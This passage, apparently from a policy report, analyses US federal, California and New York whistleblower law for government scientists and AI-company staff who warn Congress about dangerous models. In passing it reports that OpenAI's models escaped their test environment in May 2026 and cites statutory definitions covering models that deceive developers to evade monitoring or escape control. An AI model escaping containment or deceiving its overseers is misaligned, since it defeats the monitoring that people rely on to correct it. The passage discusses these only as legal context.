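Agencies have been slow to comply. When Grassley reviewed fifteen departments in 2014, only the Treasury could document that it had fully complied, and four departments did not reply. The problem has continued in the intelligence agencies. Government Executive reporter Erich Wagner wrote in *Watchdog* (2026) that the NSA's agreements did not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency failed to educate workers about their rights.

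In May 2026, OPM proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement that any agency could use. It covered nearly everything non-public, including "pre-decisional or deliberative material", which would have included an unpublished AI test report. OPM said it was trying to stop leaks to the press and that the form created no new restrictions. Grassley objected that the draft left the Office of Special Counsel out of the required statement. He also wanted the statement moved to the end, where employees sign, so they would not think they were signing away their rights. In November, two House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Greg Landsman, introduced a bill to deny funds for the plan, according to Wagner's *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge* (2026).

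OPM published the final version of its nondisclosure form on 8 December. Agencies may require employees to sign it to access sensitive information, and employees who refuse could be reassigned or fired if they need that access for their work, according to WDBO's *Trump administration lets agencies offer nondisclosure certification* (2026), an AP story. The final form preserves whistleblower protections. OPM also changed it from a contract to a certification, but lawyers still expect it to discourage whistleblowers, as Wagner reported in *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions* (2026).

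The form probably does not change what the AI centre's scientist may lawfully tell a Senate committee. But she would have signed its warning about confidential information knowing that she could lose her job over a mistake, and she might not remember the exception when she needed it.

The U.S. Senate's *Whistleblower Anti-Gag Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill numbered S. 4099, would extend the anti-gag rule slightly, to cover government corporations such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Tennessee Valley Authority (Government Executive, 2026). The WPA already protects whistleblowers at these corporations from retaliation, but its definition of "agency" excludes them from the anti-gag rule. The bill would amend that definition. Grassley introduced it on 16 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The bill would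 not affect the AI centre, which belongs to a department that must already include the statement.

### The Office of Special Counsel and the Board in 2026

A federal employee who suffers retaliation normally complains first to the Office of Special Counsel. The office investigates and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to pause the punishment. If the office finds retaliation and the agency does nothing, the office can ask the Board to order a correction. The employee can go to the Board herself if the office closes her case or 120 days pass. An employee who faces dismissal or another penalty serious enough to appeal directly can raise retaliation as a defence before the Board without waiting. An employee who loses before the Board can appeal to a federal court.

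The Office of Special Counsel also accepts disclosures of wrongdoing, which gives the scientist an indirect way to reach Congress. It has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that she is right. If so, the head of her agency must investigate and report within 60 days, or longer if the office agrees. The office then sends the report to the President and the relevant congressional committees. This is too slow for a model that comes out in three weeks, and it leaves the investigation to the agency she is complaining about. She could also brief Congress directly, which would be quicker.

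Both bodies have become less independent of the President. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a Board member, Cathy Harris, before their terms ended, and the Board then spent months without enough members to decide appeals. In July 2026 OPM issued rules that move several types of appeal from the Board to OPM itself, according to Wagner's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026) ("RIFs" are reductions in force, or layoffs). In those appeals, employees can no longer raise retaliation before the Board as a direct defence. They should still be able to reach the Board through the Office of Special Counsel, because the statute gives them that right and a regulation cannot repeal it.

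A recent Board decision may also affect employees whose job is to find problems. Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, told Government Executive that the decision "canceled normal whistleblower rights" for employees whose job descriptions permit them to act on problems they discover. Devine was supporting a bill by Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden to reverse the decision, so this is an advocate's description. A scientist who tests models for dangers is the sort of employee he described. The harder standard could apply to her memo to her supervisor about a failed test, but it should not apply to her briefing to a Senate committee, since briefing senators is presumably not part of her normal duties.

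The largest change to enforcement comes from a new federal job category, Schedule Policy/Career. In February 2026, OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* authorised departments to move "policy-influencing" career posts into this category, where managers can dismiss people more easily. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that opposed the rule, estimates that it would affect about 50,000 employees, or 2% of the federal workforce. Agencies propose positions, and the President must designate them in a separate executive order before anyone is reclassified.

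Employees in the new category are still protected by a ban on retaliation, but OPM states that their own agencies will enforce it instead of the Office of Special Counsel. OPM has supplied a model policy for the agencies to use. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that protection without independent enforcement will be "merely symbolic". OPM's director, Scott Kupor, defended the rule at a press conference, saying that disagreement would have consequences only if it led employees to try to thwart or undermine the administration's priorities (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026).

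That defence is not very reassuring for someone who wants to brief Congress. A manager could easily see an unwelcome briefing as an attempt to undermine a priority, and the manager's own agency would decide who was right. A scientist who only runs tests has a good argument that her job does not influence policy. A colleague who drafts testing standards or advises on whether a model is safe to release has a weaker one, and should check how the department has classified the job before speaking to a committee.

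## Company staff under federal contract and securities law

An engineer at the company that built the pathogen-assisting model may have seen the alarming results before the government's scientist did. The WPA does not cover her because she is not a civil servant, but two other groups of federal laws might. One protects people whose employers take federal money, and the other those whose employers sell shares to the public. Congress wrote neither with AI in mind, so her protection depends on facts about her employer that have little to do with the danger, such as whether it has signed a contract with the Pentagon.

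The table applies the four tests to each law. The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market.

| | Contractor laws | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) | Dodd-Frank Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Employee of a federal contractor, subcontractor or grantee | Employee of a listed company, of a subsidiary in its accounts, or of some of its contractors | Employee who has already reported to the SEC |
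| Subject | Misconduct tied to a contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger | Listed kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | Violations of securities law |
| Recipient | A member of Congress or a committee's representative, among others | A member or committee of Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor | The SEC |
| First step after retaliation | Complaint to an inspector general | Complaint to the Labor Department | Lawsuit in federal court |

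### What the contractor laws protect

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code covers contractors and grantees of most federal agencies. Section 4701 of Title 10 covers those of the Defense Department and NASA in nearly the same words. Under both, an employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The same protection applies to evidence of gross waste of federal money, and of gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or legal violations connected with federal contracts and grants.

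The danger category makes these laws unusually valuable to AI staff, because the engineer may have no wrongdoing to report.

Both laws list "a Member of Congress or a representative of a committee of Congress" first among the permitted recipients. The others are inspectors general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, courts and grand juries, and company managers responsible for dealing with misconduct. The list does not include reporters or state legislators, and it does not name the aides in a member's personal office. A court would probably treat an aide who takes a meeting on a member's behalf as standing in for the member, but a worker can remove the doubt by addressing a written summary to the member or by briefing committee staff.

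A worker also has to make clear that something is wrong. In *Krzesni v. Wellpinit School District* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that an employee's report to the government was not a protected disclosure because nothing in it suggested misconduct. David Krzesni ran a federally funded programme at a school district that spent about $55,000 of grant money on a trip to Hawaii without permission. He listed the trip in the annual performance report, described its benefits, and later lost his job.

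An engineer could make the same mistake by sending a committee a page of test scores. The scores might alarm a biologist, but a court would ask whether an outsider who knew the basic facts would see evidence of a danger. The engineer should state what the model can do, which safeguard failed and when the release is due. The National Law Review likewise advises contractor staff to address each of the *Chambers* factors.

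### Whether the danger must relate to the contract

Suppose the company's federal contract covers a chatbot that helps officials write memos, but the pathogen problem is in a different model that the government has never bought. Whether the contractor laws protect a briefing about that model may depend on a few words missing from those laws.

Four of the five subjects in section 4712 are expressly tied to federal contracts, grants or funds, but the danger category is not. The defence version also has no such link for danger, which it lists in a separate subparagraph. Congress has written the link in when it wanted one. The whistleblower section of the 2009 economic stimulus act, included in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026), covers a substantial and specific danger only if it is "related to the implementation or use of covered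 funds". Section 4712 has much the same list of subjects but omits those words.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services, LLC* (2023) is the most useful one for employers. A drunken colleague shoved Sana Kappouta, a linguist for a defence contractor in Baghdad, in the embassy bar. She reported it after officials pressed her to, and the company then tried to transfer her and fired her when she resisted. The Defense Department's inspector general sided with her, but the court ruled against her, even though it assumed for the appeal that the report had led to her firing. It held that reporting a violation of law is protected only if the violation relates to the purpose of the contract or affects the services the contractor provides, and that the shove did neither.

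The court also wrote more broadly that a disclosure must show "a tangible connection to the purpose of the contract", and an employer would quote that sentence against the engineer. But the case involved no danger claim, and the judges were interpreting the words "related to a Department contract". When they listed the limits Congress had placed on each category, they included only the four categories that have one.

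No court appears to have settled the point. The text favours the engineer, and the contrast with the 2009 act strengthens her argument. But a judge may find it hard to believe that Congress intended a law about federal contracts to cover a danger anywhere in any company that sells the government anything. A careful worker would therefore mention in the briefing any connection that exists, for example that the memo-writing chatbot runs on the same underlying model or depends on the same faulty safeguard.

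Staff have a stronger legal position when their concern relates to the contract. Marseilles Jefferson, a cybersecurity administrator for the contractor SAIC at a US Air Force training centre in Germany, objected in 2022 that the centre's new security head wanted to exclude some systems from security scans. He took his concerns to Air Force officials as well as to his managers. A personnel analyst advised telling him to stop using "unauthorized channels", and SAIC later dismissed him. In *Jefferson v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2026), a federal judge in Washington sent his claim under the defence contractor law to trial. She rejected his other claim, under the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud on the government, because he could not identify any money or property that SAIC had failed to hand over. His complaint resembles the one OpenAI's employees made about monitoring.

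A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about serious security incidents, such as the theft of model weights (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If the bill passed, an employee who knew that her company had concealed such a theft could report a violation obviously linked to the contract.

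### Which AI companies count as contractors

Most of the leading American developers do business with the Pentagon. In 2025 the Pentagon announced deals worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In May 2026, according to Vincent, it signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. It left out Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of the company's Claude models. Anthropic's staff would need to identify another current contract, subcontract or grant, which could be with a civilian agency. A developer whose model reaches an agency through another company's cloud service may count as a subcontractor.

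The defence contractor law may not apply to every company that has a deal with the Pentagon. The law defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency", but the Pentagon buys some AI through other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules. The Pentagon described OpenAI's 2025 award as one of these agreements when announcing it. An employer could argue that such an agreement is not a contract under the statute. The employee could reply that the company promised work in return for money, which is what most people mean by a contract. Her reading is more natural, but she would be relying on an untested argument.

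The Pentagon made this award to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A safety researcher employed by a different OpenAI entity might have to show that the two companies count as one employer, or that her employer supplies the model as a subcontractor.

The employee should not have to show that she personally works on the contract. Both statutes protect "an employee of a contractor" and do not mention the employee's duties. A practice note from Zuckerman Law (2014), a firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the laws as covering people who perform work on a government contract, and an employer might prefer that narrower reading. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Karen Fuerst v. The Housing Authority of the City of Atlanta, Georgia* (2022), the court accepted that section 4712 covered a housing authority's lawyer because the authority received federal grants. Fuerst still lost, because she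 had objected to her new chief executive's negotiating tactics and the court decided that no reasonable observer would have seen them as the kind of misconduct the law lists.

AI companies often use staff from other firms to look for flaws in their models, but the law generally lets a worker sue only her own employer. Barry Angeline, who trained disaster-relief officials in Puerto Rico through a chain of subcontractors, contacted several congressional offices about mismanagement and then lost his place on the project. He sued the company at the top of the chain in *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC*. A federal judge rejected his theory that an employee of one contractor may sue any other, but let the case continue because the law might cover a company that had employer-like powers over him. If an AI company cancelled an outside tester's access after she briefed legislators, she would probably have to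 argue that the company had similar powers over her.

Agencies must ensure that their contractors tell employees in writing about these rights, so employees can start by looking for a notice in the company handbook. A notice there is good evidence that the employer considers itself covered, though its absence proves little.

### Intelligence work and the ban on waiver

If the employer is a contractor for an intelligence agency, the contractor laws do not protect disclosures about that agency's activities or about anything the employee discovered while providing services to it. An engineer who found the pathogen flaw during routine tests at the company's own offices would normally keep her protection, but a colleague who found it while installing the model at the NSA would lose it and have to rely on the separate laws for intelligence contractors. Neither contractor law gives anyone a right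 to reveal classified information.

Under the text of the law, the exclusion applies only if the company works for an intelligence agency and the disclosure came from or concerned that agency's work. Most of the Pentagon is not an intelligence agency. Employers may try to interpret the exclusion more broadly. In a case before the DoD Office of Inspector General (2019), the company Willowheart argued that it was exempt because its contract required access to classified intelligence. If needing access were enough, the agreements of May 2026 might take many AI staff outside the law.

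Both statutes provide that no "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment" can waive employees' rights and remedies, so an NDA does not allow the company to fire the engineer for a protected briefing. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing* adds that the government may not spend federal funds on a contract that requires employees to waive these protections.

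If the company fires her anyway, she can complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. The agency head can then order the company to reinstate her and pay compensation. She only has to show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning that it played some part. If the agency refuses to help or takes too long, she can ask for a jury trial in federal court. The inspector general may well be slow. HCAMag's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* describes a worker who agreed to give an inspector general an extra 180 days. The office missed that deadline too, and a court dismissed his attempt to make it finish.

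### Sarbanes-Oxley protects a briefing about fraud

Under SOX (18 U.S.C. § 1514A), a listed company also may not punish an employee for giving information about certain conduct to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, or a supervisor. The employee must reasonably believe the conduct breaks the federal laws against mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, an SEC rule, or a federal law on fraud against shareholders.

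Danger is not on the list of subjects SOX covers, so an engineer who tells a senator that a model could help someone make a pathogen has no protection under it, however strong her evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* likewise says that SOX may protect staff at listed companies with AI products if the disclosure implicates fraud or an SEC rule.

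There is some dispute over how closely an employee's disclosure must match the listed categories. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions required it to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of them. The Labor Department's review board dropped that standard in 2011 as too strict, but the Ninth Circuit quoted it again in *Krzesni*. Staff in California would be wise to meet it. They need not cite a section number, but they should say who was misled, by what statement, and how the company's own records contradict it.

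An employee first files a complaint with the Labor Department and can move to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. She does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS* in 2024.

### Which AI companies SOX covers

SOX applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. These include Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Since 2010 the law has also covered subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent's consolidated accounts, including Alphabet's subsidiary Google DeepMind. But courts have generally refused to apply the provision to people who work abroad, so DeepMind's London staff should look to British law.

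A listed company's investment in an AI company does not necessarily bring the AI company's staff within SOX. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI but does not consolidate OpenAI's accounts with its own, so OpenAI's staff are probably not covered through that stake.

A private company comes under SOX when its registration takes effect, not when it announces plans for a listing or files a draft registration. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX should check their employer's current status in the SEC's public database before a briefing, rather than rely on what was true when they joined. A company with a very large number of shareholders may have to register even without a listing.

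Some employees of private companies are protected because their employer works for a public company. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), two employees of private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds said their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about fraud. The funds were public but had no employees, so a law that covered only the funds' staff would have protected nobody. The Supreme Court held that SOX also forbids a public company's contractor to retaliate against the contractor's own employees. As *Angeline* recounts, the majority reasoned that firing and demotion are actions employers take against their own workers, and that a contractor could hardly reinstate another company's workers.

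Three dissenting justices thought this reading was far too broad, writing that it would let a babysitter bring a federal case against a parent who happened to work for Walmart. The majority replied that it did not need to define the law's outer limit, since the Fidelity workers were the kind of people the law was meant to protect. Lower courts have since tended to require that the fraud involve the public company, or at least the contractor's work for it.

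*Lawson* may therefore protect AI staff at private firms in limited circumstances. If a private developer supplied a model to a listed bank, and an engineer learned that her employer was helping the bank deceive its shareholders about how well the model worked, she could reasonably rely on *Lawson*. If she learned only that her employer was deceiving its own private investors, *Lawson* would probably not protect her, even though securities fraud is illegal in private companies too.

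### When a false safety statement is fraud

A company can defraud shareholders with a statement about safety if the statement is false or misleading about a fact that would matter to a reasonable investor, and the company knew the truth or was reckless about it. The statement must also be the kind that investors rely on. A listed company's annual report clearly qualifies, and a blog post can qualify if investors are likely to read it.

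The nearest precedent is the SEC's case against Boeing. After the first of two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal review had already found that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. In 2022, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the charge that it had misled investors. Although the SEC has no power over aircraft design, it could act on what Boeing told shareholders about the design, and it could treat an AI company's safety claims the same way.

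A vague assurance, such as a company's claim that it takes safety seriously, rarely counts as a false statement of fact, because an engineer who disputes it is expressing a difference of opinion. She can show a false statement of fact if the company wrote that no model goes on sale before passing a named biological test and she has the record of a model that failed and went on sale anyway. She must then explain why investors would care. A failed test on an obscure feature might not affect the share price, but a failure that could bring lawsuits or drive away the company's largest customers very likely would.

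A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed users' private data on its social network, but Alphabet told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over those reports in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed AI company would mislead investors in the same way if its models had escaped their test environment, as OpenAI's did in May 2026, and it then warned only that they "could" one day behave unexpectedly. An employee who knew of the escapes and briefed a Senate committee on the misleading warning would have a good claim to protection under SOX.

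The main change for staff after a listing is that the company must keep describing its risks to investors, and insiders can compare each description with the internal record.

SOX may also cover lies to customers. A federal appeals court decided in 2013 that the law's mail and wire fraud categories do not require harm to shareholders. On that reading, an employee of a listed company could report to Congress that the company had won a hospital's business by inventing test results.

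A worker can stretch a fraud claim only so far. *9th Circ. Backs Honeywell Over Engineer's Retaliation Claims* (Setty, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled against a former Honeywell engineer who had raised concerns about avionics software in a Boeing defence contract, because any fraud on the government was too remote. A claim of fraud on investors has the same weakness, since almost any product flaw might eventually disappoint shareholders. An engineer whose real concern is the flaw therefore can't rely on recasting it as fraud after she has been fired.

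### Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has better remedies than SOX, including double back pay and the right to go straight to court. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court took Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower literally. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, had reported suspected violations to senior managers, who fired him. He missed the deadline for a SOX complaint. The justices held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not told the SEC. For the same reason, it does not protect an employee who tells only Congress.

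If an employee of a listed company reports fraud to the SEC before briefing Congress, Dodd-Frank can therefore protect the briefing too. The SEC report makes her a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank, which then also covers disclosures that SOX protects. If she goes to the SEC only after being dismissed, it is too late for a Dodd-Frank claim over that dismissal. Unlike SOX, Dodd-Frank also applies to private employers. If an employee of an unlisted developer tells the SEC that the company lied to investors, Dodd-Frank protects that report, though probably not a separate briefing to a senator. An SEC rule also prohibits contracts that impede such reports to the agency.

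Under Dodd-Frank, a person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. In 2023, the SEC made a single award of $279 million. The prospect of an award could make a real difference to an AI worker deciding whether to speak at the risk of forfeiting equity.

Briefing Congress does not by itself earn a worker an SEC whistleblower award, but it can affect one. If she gives the SEC the same information within 120 days of giving it to Congress, the SEC treats it as received on the earlier date, which helps if someone else reports in the meantime. She must also provide the information voluntarily, so she may lose her claim if congressional investigators demand it before she has gone to the SEC. A worker who would rather testify under subpoena should talk to a securities lawyer before the subpoena arrives.

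### Finance law as a model for AI

The most relevant feature of finance law that an AI statute could usefully copy here is SOX's explicit mention of Congress, which spares an employee any argument about whether a senator is a proper audience. The 2021 anti-money-laundering law also names Congress, but Dodd-Frank does not, to employees' disadvantage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send retaliation complaints to the Labor Department as SOX does, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

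Finance also has a regulator that already has the power to act on a problem an employee reports to Congress. The SEC can demand documents, fine a company and bar its executives from running others. A congressional committee can investigate and embarrass a company, and can write a new law, but it cannot impose a fine or order a product off the market.

AI has no obvious equivalent, because Congress has not passed an industry-wide AI law for any agency to enforce. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that light regulation makes disclosures more important, because the authorities have fewer other ways to learn what companies are doing. That is a good argument for protecting AI staff, but light regulation also means the finance model would not work in full, because the agency receiving the information might have no power to use it.

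Rewards depend even more heavily on a regulator. Dodd-Frank awards are a share of the sanctions, so there is no award unless a rule was broken. The engineer with the pathogen results might prevent a disaster and receive no award, while a colleague who found a misleading sentence in an annual report could receive a large one. A future AI law could pay fixed sums from a public fund instead, but somebody would have to decide how much to pay for a warning when the harm never happened. Large rewards would also give companies an easy way to attack a source's motives.

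SOX's greatest weakness as a model for an AI statute is the narrow range of subjects it covers. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* begins with the principle that protection should extend to disclosures of threats to the public interest, but SOX protects the public only as investors or as victims of fraud. If a listed company honestly told shareholders that its next AI model might help terrorists, and released it anyway, it could fire an engineer for repeating the warning to Congress without violating SOX. The contractor laws cover warnings like hers, but they protect her only if her employer does qualifying business with the government. An AI statute would do better to combine the contractor laws' list of subjects with SOX's procedure, and to drop the requirement of a government contract.

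## Company staff under California, New York, British and EU law

If the engineer who found the pathogen problem works for a company with no federal contract and no listed shares, her best protection probably comes from the law where she works. California has rules specifically for AI staff, but New York's general whistleblower law is much more useful to someone who wants to brief a legislator.

### California's AI safety law

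California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold, though other companies have probably passed it with newer models.

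The Act, printed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), forbids a frontier developer to punish a "covered employee" for two kinds of disclosure, or to prevent them by contract. One is a violation of the Act's own transparency rules. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

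- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The pathogen result fits the first form, and the engineer could reasonably believe that a release would endanger more than 50 people. The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring would have found it harder to qualify. A model that attacks another company's computers on its own fits the second form, but the employees would also have needed grounds to expect mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The second form does not cover an attack that human criminals direct, however large it is. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a model might endanger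 hundreds of people at different times and in different ways without risking a "single incident" large enough to count.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, thefts of model weights that cause loss, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The institute thinks the wording probably covers most staff whose work relates to safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, but a court could limit it to a specialist team. An engineer who ran the biological tests should qualify on any reading. A colleague who trained the model and happened to see the results might not, and neither would a contractor hired to look for flaws.

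### Whether Congress is a "federal authority"

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, to "a federal authority", to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI notes that the phrase can be read broadly but may not include members of Congress.

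An employee could argue that Congress is a federal authority in any ordinary sense. The drafters chose "authority", a wider word than the "agency" in California's general whistleblower law, and told courts to construe the Act liberally.

Her employer would have good replies. The same Act's rules on urgent incidents use "authority" for bodies that can respond, "including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". The drafters wrote "the federal government" when they meant the government as a whole. They could also have copied SOX, which lists members and committees of Congress separately from federal agencies.

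No court appears to have decided whether legislators count as an "authority" under SB 53. A committee that can issue subpoenas has a better claim than a member who cannot, so a worker who has to rely on SB 53 should brief a committee. She could also report first to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is clearly a federal authority. The law would protect that report even if it did not protect the briefing, although the company could then claim that it fired her only for the briefing.

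State legislators are not on the list, but the Attorney General or the state's Office of Emergency Services may pass an employee's report to the Legislature after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the Attorney General must also send legislators an anonymised annual summary of such reports. The engineer can ask the Attorney General to forward her report, but the Act neither requires the office to do so nor sets a deadline.

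### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees. The San Francisco Public Press traced their removal to a few days in early September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the recent amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details.

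The amendments also departed from the advice of Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel. In June 2025, the panel had recommended that the state protect contractors and third parties as well. The Signals Network, which had supported an early draft, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said a worker would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

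The critics are right about who lost protection, but some overstate what an employee must prove. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists, and need not prove that disaster would follow. The Public Press describes the law as protecting workers mostly after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition helps determine which employees the law covers, not what they may report. The threshold is still a serious obstacle, because a covered employee who expects an accident to kill 40 people has no protection for saying so unless she can also point to a broken law or enough property damage.

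Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that wider protection would have let more people use it unfairly against companies, and that the drafters had taken the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. The worry about secrets seems overdone, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and colleagues, not to newspapers, and exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. Wiener defended the law as a "very bold new step" because it protects warnings about practices that may be lawful. It does go further than California's general whistleblower law, though federal contractor staff already had similar protection.

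The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed even the amended bill. They objected to a special whistleblower law for one industry and argued that existing laws already covered AI. In their letter, they mistakenly cited SOX, which protects people who report fraud, as a law that protects people who report dangers to public health or safety. An AI worker could easily make the same mistake and overestimate her protection under existing law.

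California may be able to fix some of these problems without new legislation. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the state could make the protections much better by how it interprets them. It could start with a broad official reading of "covered employee", though that reading would not bind a court.

### California's general whistleblower law

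California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. The section, as published on FindLaw, forbids employers to retaliate against someone who gives information to, or testifies before, "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". A state Senate committee holding a hearing on AI safety fits that description. A congressional committee probably does too, because the section refers to "any" public body.

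A private call to a state legislator's office is less clearly protected if nobody there has opened an inquiry. Section 1102.5 also protects disclosures to a "government or law enforcement agency", but a court might well decide that a legislator's office is not an agency. Before handing over anything important, a worker can reduce the risk by asking to be invited to give evidence to a committee inquiry.

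SB 53 makes this older law more useful to AI staff by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow the safety framework they publish. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who are not "covered" to report violations of these rules under section 1102.5.

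A salesperson who learned that her company had skipped a test promised in its framework could therefore tell a committee hearing about it. She would not have to work on safety or estimate how many people might die. For most California staff, this is the most legally secure way to brief a legislator. It does not help the pathogen engineer if her company followed its framework, reported the results truthfully and decided to release the model anyway.

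Section 1102.5 also does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. The salesperson should therefore say which test the company skipped and leave out how the company trained the model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) gives some whistleblowers immunity from lawsuits over trade secrets but does not protect them from dismissal. SB 53's whistleblower sections contain no trade secret exception.

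The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect relatives, but the general law, section 1102.5, bars an employer from punishing an employee because a family member made a protected disclosure. That could matter in the San Francisco area, where, according to the institute, both members of a couple often work in AI.

### New York protects briefings to almost any legislator

New York's Labor Law section 740, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects disclosures to Congress, any state legislature and any elected local body, "or any member or employee thereof". The engineer could talk to a US senator's caseworker, a lawyer for a committee in Albany or a member of the New York City Council. The wording covers personal aides, whose status is unclear under the federal contractor laws.

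Section 740 also covers any activity, policy or practice of the employer that the employee reasonably believes breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths. It protects former employees too, as well as individual contractors who are not themselves employers. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and they single out New York as the exception.

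In 2022, New York extended section 740 to employees who report dangers that involve no violation of law. Before then, an employee generally had to show an actual violation that created the danger, so older court decisions are a poor guide. Courts may well borrow the *Chambers* factors, which would make a remote or speculative AI risk as hard to fit into section 740 as into the federal laws.

The main trap is a rule about telling the employer first. Before she discloses a problem to a legislator, the employee must make a good-faith effort to bring it to a supervisor's attention and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct it. She can skip this step in five situations:

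1. There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
2. She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence.
3. The problem could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare.
4. She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone.
5. She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

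If the pathogen engineer's managers had read her report and shelved it, the fifth exception would fit well. The first might also apply if release were only days away. But a worker who can safely send her supervisor a short, dated email should do so, because otherwise she would have to persuade a court that an exception applied. If New York law had covered the two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives, they would probably have satisfied the rule, provided they then gave the company time to respond.

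The duty to tell the employer first applies only to disclosures that the employee makes on her own initiative. A separate paragraph of section 740 protects anyone who gives information to, or testifies before, a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, and it imposes no such duty. An invitation from a committee is therefore useful in New York as well as in California.

### The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section

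New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill originally included whistleblower protections and that legislators removed them in an earlier amendment. The rewritten version, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, has none either.

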